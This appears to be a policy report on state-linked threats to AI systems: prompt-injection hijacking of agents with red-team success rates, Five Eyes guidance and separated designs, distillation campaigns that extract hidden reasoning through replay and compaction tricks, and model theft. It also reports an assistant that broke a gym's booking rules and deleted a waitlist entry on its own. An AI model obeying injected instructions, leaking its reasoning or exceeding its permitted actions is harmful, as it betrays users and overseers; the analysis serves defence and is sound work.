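Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft started repairs by April and finished them in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Because Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, they protected every customer at once, with nothing to install. But for about four months, customers could not have known they were at risk. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

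The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. OpenAI fixed it in August 2025, about two months after receiving the report. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have detected the theft. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

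### Hijacking tests

CAISI's tests, published in January 2025, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich that gives an agent ordinary jobs in a simulated office, travel service, chat system or bank, and plants attacks in what it reads. In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office jobs to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them.

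The 11% therefore mainly measured how well the model resisted attacks its developer could have prepared for. An intelligence service would write its own attacks, so the 81% better indicates what a ministry using that model would have faced.

Repeated tries also helped the attacker. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, including running a harmful program and emailing the user's largest files to a stranger. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, three tries would have brought the rate to 92%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time, and a defender needs to know which. CAISI found that the file theft rarely succeeded but would do great damage, while the harmful program was both damaging and likely to work.

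*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later and much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. To succeed, a contestant generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, the contestant had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

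These rates could overstate or understate a foreign officer's chance of success. Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages the officer usually wouldn't have. But the rates also include every failed experiment by every beginner. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition, so it helped to keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200).

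An attacker may not need to know which model his target uses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A hostile service could therefore test its attacks on the most resistant model it can subscribe to.

Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The attacks from the competition also serve as a benchmark for new models. The table combines Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February, with later results from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

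| Model and setting | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
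| Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 ranged from perfectly resistant to quite easy to hijack, depending on the job it was doing, so buyers should ask for results from the setting where the agent will work. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

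Other models are much more vulnerable to these attacks. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of 19 models from several companies, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The benchmarks differ too much to compare these figures directly with those for Opus 5, but a ministry that chooses a cheaper model may be giving up a lot of protection.

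### Has a state done it?

The nearest public case involves UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group put a prompt inside a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that examine code. The group presumably mentioned nuclear weapons so that a model would refuse to continue. This is prompt injection against a defender's tool, but the group was trying to stop the tool from working and didn't take over an agent. "Russia-aligned" also leaves open whether the Russian government ran, backed or merely tolerated the operation.

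The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud has also used hostile prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents. It said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. Nobody appears to have attributed them to the Chinese state, but they show that a large online service can send instructions to its customers' agents.

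The lack of an attributed case is only weak evidence that states haven't tried this, since most of the competition's winning attacks left no sign in the agent's answer. But states may have had little need for a newer method when they could steal passwords with ordinary phishing emails.

### The argument that the flaw is permanent

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully remove the flaw. The title of his piece refers to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can't run the text as a command.

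Programmers have no equivalent for language models. A model processes every token the same way, whether it comes from the ministry or from a spy. Developers can train the model to prefer its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or look for suspicious wording, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

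He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which led to a decade of website breaches before safer designs became normal.

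OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee from current models. But it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, and the results for Opus 5 suggest that training can make success rare. An attack success rate of 2% after 15 tries might be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, whose worst mistake is a double booking, but it would be alarming for Kestrel, where a single success could expose two countries' intelligence reports.

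### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from the five countries published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote together. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents. The agencies sort the risks into five kinds:

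- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from poor setup, such as checking an agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
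- **Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts in ways that nobody wanted. An agent that has to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also put prompt injection here.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and data. One hijacked agent can pass false information or hostile instructions to others that trust it.
- **Accountability risks** arise because several agents may contribute to one decision and leave long, scattered logs, so investigators struggle to find out which one went wrong.

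Much of the advice would reduce the damage from a hijacking without preventing it. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and only the access that its task requires. An agent should get temporary credentials for sensitive actions when it needs them, and it should never be able to change its own privileges.

They also advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and to be able to return to an earlier, known-good state. An Australian incident in August 2026 shows why. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant reportedly took this shortcut on its own, with no hostile text involved.

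Reversibility helps less against espionage, because a ministry can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't make a document secret again once a foreign officer has read it. For secrets, the more important advice is to require a person's approval before the agent does anything where a mistake could do serious harm. The agencies' examples include sending data out of the network, resetting systems and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recognise that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is a good reason to reserve approval for a few serious actions.

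The agencies' broadest limit is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Under this rule, the ministry's assistant could sort enquiries from the public but not search an archive of negotiating papers, and nobody would build Kestrel with an agent. Yet the agencies also note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, so some of their readers have presumably exceeded the limit already.

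An agent is most valuable where it has access to sensitive information and the freedom to act on it. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that many US agencies could gain enormous value from agents but don't deploy them because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. Caution can also harm security if it leaves US analysts working more slowly than a rival's. The institute also lists hijacking among the three main challenges to agent security and wants government and industry to work on them together.

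The agencies respond that the limit is temporary. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, testing continuously, and giving an agent more access and independence as it proves reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added in July that organisations will benefit most from agents if they deploy them thoughtfully and govern them well. That claim is uncontroversial but hard to test. Gradual deployment is the better response because it lets an organisation learn from minor mistakes, but it relies on tests that can show when an agent is ready for more. The agencies themselves say that gaps in current tests make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and they set no standard that an agent could meet to earn access to sensitive work.

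### Designs that separate orders from data

Designers can avoid some of this dilemma by building the separation the model lacks into the surrounding software. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) reports that some organisations already use such designs, along with older measures such as least privilege.

The simplest defense is to mark outside text. The software puts labels around an email, for example, and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to read. David C cites Microsoft research showing that marking makes injection harder. Marking barely reduces the model's usefulness, but the labels are also text in the same input, and the model may still obey instructions between them.

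A stricter rule lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A stranger can't search the ministry's archive, so an assistant reading a stranger's email can't search it either. The officer's attack then fails even if the model follows all his instructions. But the assistant also can't look up the file an honest correspondent asks about. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

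A more elaborate approach keeps some of that ability by dividing the work. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on it. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant to send Thursday's agenda to the person who asked for it this morning.

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the sender's address, fetches the agenda and sends it.
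2. A reading model, which has no tools, goes through the email and returns only an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before anything leaves the ministry, the software applies fixed rules. It might let a public agenda go to an outside address but stop a confidential one until the clerk approves.

A hostile sentence in the email can't add a search for the negotiating position, because the planning model finished writing the program without reading the email. The sentence might still cause the reading model to return the wrong address, so the software also has to track the data and check it against the rules. The same idea would improve the two-model version of Kestrel, in which one model reads the web and passes on a summary. If the reading model could return only a date, a place name from a fixed list, or a yes or no,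 it could still report something false, but it couldn't pass on an instruction.

This design makes the assistant less flexible. The clerk can no longer tell it to handle whatever requests come in the morning's emails, because the planner would have to read the emails to make a plan. Somebody must also write rules for every tool and update them when the ministry's work changes. If the rules are too strict, the clerk will get constant requests for approval and may stop reading them.

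Even without such designs, an agent that resists hijacking can become less useful when attacked. In the *INFUSE* tests, attackers succeeded only 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of its assigned work that the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present, possibly because it stops working when it notices something suspicious. An attacker who only wanted to delay the ministry's mail could therefore do so without hijacking the agent.

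*AutoRedClaw* (2026) compares two coding agents on 30 attacks. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, obeyed 16.7% of them and completed 36.7% of its tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, obeyed 23.3% and completed 70.0%. These results are weak evidence of a trade-off between security and task completion, because Claude Code was hijacked only two fewer times than Codex (five against seven). The agents also ran different models, so Claude Code may have completed fewer tasks for reasons unrelated to security.

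How much usefulness an agent loses under a separated design depends heavily on the work. An office that uses an agent for fixed jobs, such as logging enquiries or booking rooms, would lose little, because the planner can write the whole program in advance. An intelligence analyst who wants an agent to follow a lead from document to document would lose much more, because each document determines what the agent should do next.

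## How much of a model can a rival copy by asking it questions?

To copy a model by distillation, a rival asks it questions and trains his own model on the answers. Unlike hijacking an AI agent, this doesn't require the model to misbehave. Anthropic alone counts about 190 million exchanges with its models by five Chinese companies in 2026, and three US agencies have accused six Chinese companies by name. Large-scale copying very probably happened, although most of the public evidence comes from the American companies that own the models. It is much less clear how much of China's AI progress the copying explains.

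### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an efficient way to transfer skills to a smaller model with minimal loss of performance. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

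A developer who owns the teacher can use its probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ p(token)·log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and q is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student learns the right answer, how confident to be in it, and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

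An outside customer usually sees only the text, not the teacher's probabilities. The program then treats each token the teacher wrote as correct and reduces its −log q, so the student learns "Canberra" and nothing about Sydney. The customer could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. But measuring Sydney's 8% to within about one percentage point would take roughly 740 answers (0.08 × 0.92 / 0.01²), and the customer would generally learn more from 740 different questions.

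Written-out reasoning makes up for much of what the customer can't see. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, producing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A student model that picks the right next step half the time would complete a ten-step problem about once in 1,024 tries, so learning by trial and error would use most of its computing on failed attempts. A trace supplies all ten steps at once. It may also include the teacher's wrong turns and corrections, which is why the security company Xint considers raw reasoning much richer training data than final answers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI tested part of this claim by training student models on coding and defensive security work. Those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries, as reported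 by O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how much a student model can gain from a teacher. DeepSeek trained an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce. The student then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, it solved 47.0%. The distillation was legitimate because DeepSeek owned R1.

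That student was already a capable model before it was trained on R1's reasoning, so a rival still has to build or download a good base model. The student also learns mainly the kinds of work the questions cover, so it may come close to its teacher in mathematics but remain well behind in law or obscure facts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that a distilled model does not automatically inherit the safeguards of the model it copies, such as refusing harmful requests. It adds that in Anthropic's own experiments, distillation helped models gain dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The report gives no figures for those experiments, but the claim is plausible because a model that reasons better will tend to do better at most things.

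### What it costs

Developers charge by the token, at prices that vary by model and change often. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would cost $25,000. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had been 5,000 tokens long, buying them from another company at that price would have cost about $100,000.

Training a large model costs far more than buying output from one. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Buying a billion tokens would add less than 0.5 per cent to that. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

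Very large campaigns cost more. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the answers totaled 151 billion tokens and would have cost about $3.8 million at the assumed price, not counting the charge for the questions. A rival may pay less than the list price by sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many users or by using stolen payment cards. It also has to pay to train the student model, but it saves much of the cost of discovering how to make a model reason well.

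### What the companies have reported

Just Security traces suspicion of DeepSeek to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use a model. It also reports that after R1 appeared, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

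The companies gave more detail in February 2026. OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US developers, according to Computer Weekly. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, and that Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

By September, Anthropic's figures were much larger. It named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

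| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. Alibaba then turned the transcripts into training data for its Qwen models.

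According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude questions from their own customers. Moonshot sometimes silently forwarded requests to Claude and returned its answers to people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who reached its models through coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its users' past conversations through Claude, apparently without sending them Claude's answers. Real customers' questions make good training data because they cover the work that people want done.

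The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and services that people used to access Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the company to collect users' exchanges with those models.

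Anthropic's totals measure how heavily these companies used Claude, not how much they copied. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu used it mostly to tidy up reasoning Zhipu had already captured. Anthropic sells a competing product, and outsiders cannot check its attributions against the account records. But even if only 1% of Alibaba's exchanges became training data, that would be about 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used in its own experiment.

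### How rivals got at hidden reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic try to protect their models' reasoning by showing customers only a summary. In long conversations, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue the work, so the company gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, or a reference to a stored copy, to send back with the next request. The customer can't read the reasoning, but the company's servers turn it back into plain text for the model.

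A rival can extract a model's encrypted reasoning without breaking the encryption. The rival saves the reasoning from one conversation, inserts it into a new one and asks the model to write it out, perhaps as a translation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did this to Claude.

OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators "did not break our encryption" or gain direct access to stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it had fully stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published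 no technical evidence for the link.

In August researchers published *Stolen Thoughts*, a paper showing that they could feed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The attack affected Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI responded by stopping customers from replaying reasoning into other models, but Xint soon found a way round the fix, which it made public on 26 October. Mascellino describes how it worked:

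1. Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, reason through a task.
2. It used OpenAI's compaction feature, which shortens a long conversation into an encrypted item, to pack the reasoning into such an item. The August fix did not cover this step because compaction ran on the same model that had done the reasoning.
3. It gave the item to two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and asked them to repeat their input word for word.

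Xint recovered the reasoning at every effort level it tested. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, about two months after Xint found it, and paid a $6,000 bounty. Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation, but it did not report training a model on the reasoning it extracted. The flaw had the same cause as prompt injection. An attacker can get a model to repeat secret text it has received, so the company has to control which text each model receives.

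### What the US agencies allege

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list of seven companies leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Company | Examples of models copied | Skills the agencies say it wanted |
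|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, using tools |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
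| StepFun | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, acting as an agent |

The agencies say Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also say MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

American developers don't offer their models in China, so the Chinese companies often use resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and spreads its customers' requests across them. Anthropic says resellers often use fake or stolen payment cards, as well as access keys stolen from legitimate businesses. Some also save their customers' exchanges with the models and sell them. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

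The agencies recommend that American developers look for unusual accounts, prompts and patterns of use. They also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful as training data, and share intelligence with one another, with cloud companies and with the services that resell access to several models.

### Does the advisory hold up?

Some details of the allegations by the NSA, CISA and FBI are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but most of these came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The later models include Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September).

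DeepSeek released several versions of its models under the same names, which could explain much of this. It released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several new versions of V3, up to V3.2 in December. Answers from Claude 3.7 could have gone into the May version of R1, and answers from GPT-5 into V3.2. But the reused names don't explain how DeepSeek could have copied Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the agencies say it took the data between late 2024 and mid-2025, before that model's release. Either the dates are wrong or the list mixes several campaigns. The list is weak evidence about the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

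The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone may train on its outputs, so it doesn't belong in an account of how proprietary abilities were stolen. The agencies may have listed every American model that Moonshot used.

Anthropic's account also doesn't support the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic, reporting in the same month as the agencies, says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had other sources, such as intercepted communications, but readers can't tell whether they did.

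The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity, but not that it directed it. If they used the US intelligence community's standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. The advisory's discussion of attribution repeats this judgement without giving the evidence for it. Beijing could hardly have missed the accusations American officials had been making in public since early 2025, so it is easy to believe that it was aware in the loose sense of knowing about them.

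Anthropic's report contains evidence that the Chinese state did not closely direct the distillation. Moonshot forwarded customer requests to Claude that included surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic considers the user who uploaded the records likely to be affiliated with the Chinese armed forces. DeepSeek forwarded work that exposed passwords for a Russian government database. A Chinese intelligence service running the operation would probably not have let such material reach an American company. Some officials may still have known about the distillation without knowing how the companies collected their questions.

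OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each reported similar activity, so these problems don't undermine the central accusation. But they suggest that the agencies assembled the details loosely, which matters if officials want to use the advisory to justify sanctions.

### The replies and the argument over China's progress

During peer review of its 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. These statements concern the original R1, not the campaigns alleged in 2026. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but its article includes no reply from the company.

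China's embassy in Washington called the White House's first accusation, in April 2026, "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. China's commerce ministry later defended distillation as a neutral technique. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai similarly presents it as a widely accepted industry practice that American companies have turned into a national security issue.

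The Chinese side is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American companies have a commercial motive, since free Chinese models compete with their products. But calling distillation neutral doesn't answer the allegations about false identities and stolen cards, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers. It also doesn't help customers whose private conversations ended up with a foreign company.

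American officials and analysts disagree about how much the copying matters. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company may use a cheap method heavily without depending on it. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike quoted by Just Security, more cautiously calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it as one way China makes up for its shortage of computing power. According to the same report, China has the talent, energy and data to rival American developers.

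The best test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do this with their own models and data, and they have little reason to publish the results. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen suggests that the gain could be large for reasoning. But the model that taught Qwen was also Chinese, so a Chinese company that lost access to Claude could still learn from a Chinese model.

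Outsiders may soon get indirect evidence of how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences considerably in the second half of 2026, so if distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, Chinese models should start to fall further behind during 2027. If they don't, either the defences have failed or the copying mattered less than the agencies believe.

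### Which defences work?

**Unusual accounts** are easiest to spot when the copying is crude. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds, day and night. A busy programming agent might match this rate, but thousands of new accounts doing so at once would stand out.

A patient copier can send fewer prompts from each account. The 4,000 users that OpenAI noticed in late July had sent an average of four prompts each. Moonshot's forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts, at fewer than six per account per day, and the questions looked genuine because real customers had written them. To spot such copying, developers have to rely on what the accounts share, such as network addresses, payment details or a repeated instruction to reveal reasoning. Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to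 the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Anthropic also makes some suspicious users prove their identity. Checking everyone would make fraud more expensive, but it would also put off honest customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said that AI companies generally face this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

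**Hiding reasoning** denies rivals the most valuable training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes several layers of protection. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item.

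Those are big improvements, but a copier needs only a few methods that work. Anthropic caught one company sending more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but even a 0.2% success rate would produce about 24 working tricks from 12,000 attempts. The company then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. The developer has to notice that campaign and block those tricks before the copier has collected enough data.

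Restricting access to a model's reasoning also affects honest customers. O'Shei, a software writer, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave out the detail that would have warned them. OpenAI's software now also drops the saved reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message. This blocks a common extraction trick but may inconvenience programmers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

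**Altering answers** to suspected copiers is the most troubling of the agencies' three recommendations. Suppose 15,000 of a developer's ten million customers are copiers. A detector that catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 14,250 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers. If the developer blocks them all, the honest customers can complain and get their accounts back, but if it quietly gives them worse answers, they may put faulty code into a hospital's software and never learn why it failed.

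Secretly degrading answers may hurt honest customers more than copiers, since the agencies themselves say that the Chinese companies test answers for this kind of interference. If the interference works, it could also harm companies in allied countries that use Chinese open-weight models, because faults that an American developer planted in the training data could reach those models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that foreign developers who rely on distillation should have "little confidence" in the reliability of their models, according to Axios. Users of those models would have the same reason to doubt them. Refusing a request or withholding the reasoning is safer than secretly degrading the answer, because the customer can see what has happened.

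**Sharing intelligence** has fewer drawbacks. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one developer's list of resellers can help the others. One developer's defences can also push copiers towards another. When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. OpenAI has shared information about the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum, and the White House has promised to tell companies what the government knows about the copiers' tactics.

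### Sanctions and new laws

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks distillation is ultimately a technical problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI has still joined Anthropic in pressing the US government to act, and Trump administration officials have threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. The State Department has also sent a cable warning of copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

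A developer acting alone has limited legal options. It can sue a customer for breaking its terms of use, but the account may be under a false name and a reseller's address, and a California court order is hard to enforce in China. Prosecutors could charge resellers with fraud over the stolen cards and keys, but only if they can reach the resellers. Just Security argues that the government should use its existing legal powers in increasingly severe stages.

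Sanctions would hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba has a large international business to lose, while a smaller developer that sells mainly inside China might be largely unaffected. Sanctions would also have little effect on a model that is already public, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Lawfare doubted that the plan the White House announced in April would frighten China's AI companies.

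Both houses of Congress were working on legislation against unauthorised distillation in May 2026, according to Fudan University. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be introduced again. Legislators will need to define the offence carefully, because a ban on training with another model's outputs would catch many American start-ups and university researchers. A law against obtaining those outputs through false identities or stolen credentials would target the conduct that Anthropic and the agencies describe.

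## Could a foreign intelligence service steal a frontier model?

A leading intelligence service could probably steal a frontier model's weights if it made the theft a top priority, because AI companies' security staff are still working out how to stop such an operation. The thief would then have the model itself, rather than the imitation a rival can make by asking the model questions. But nobody appears to have shown publicly that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The two best-known espionage cases at AI companies involve Google's technical documents and a recording device in an OpenAI meeting room.

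### What the thief gets

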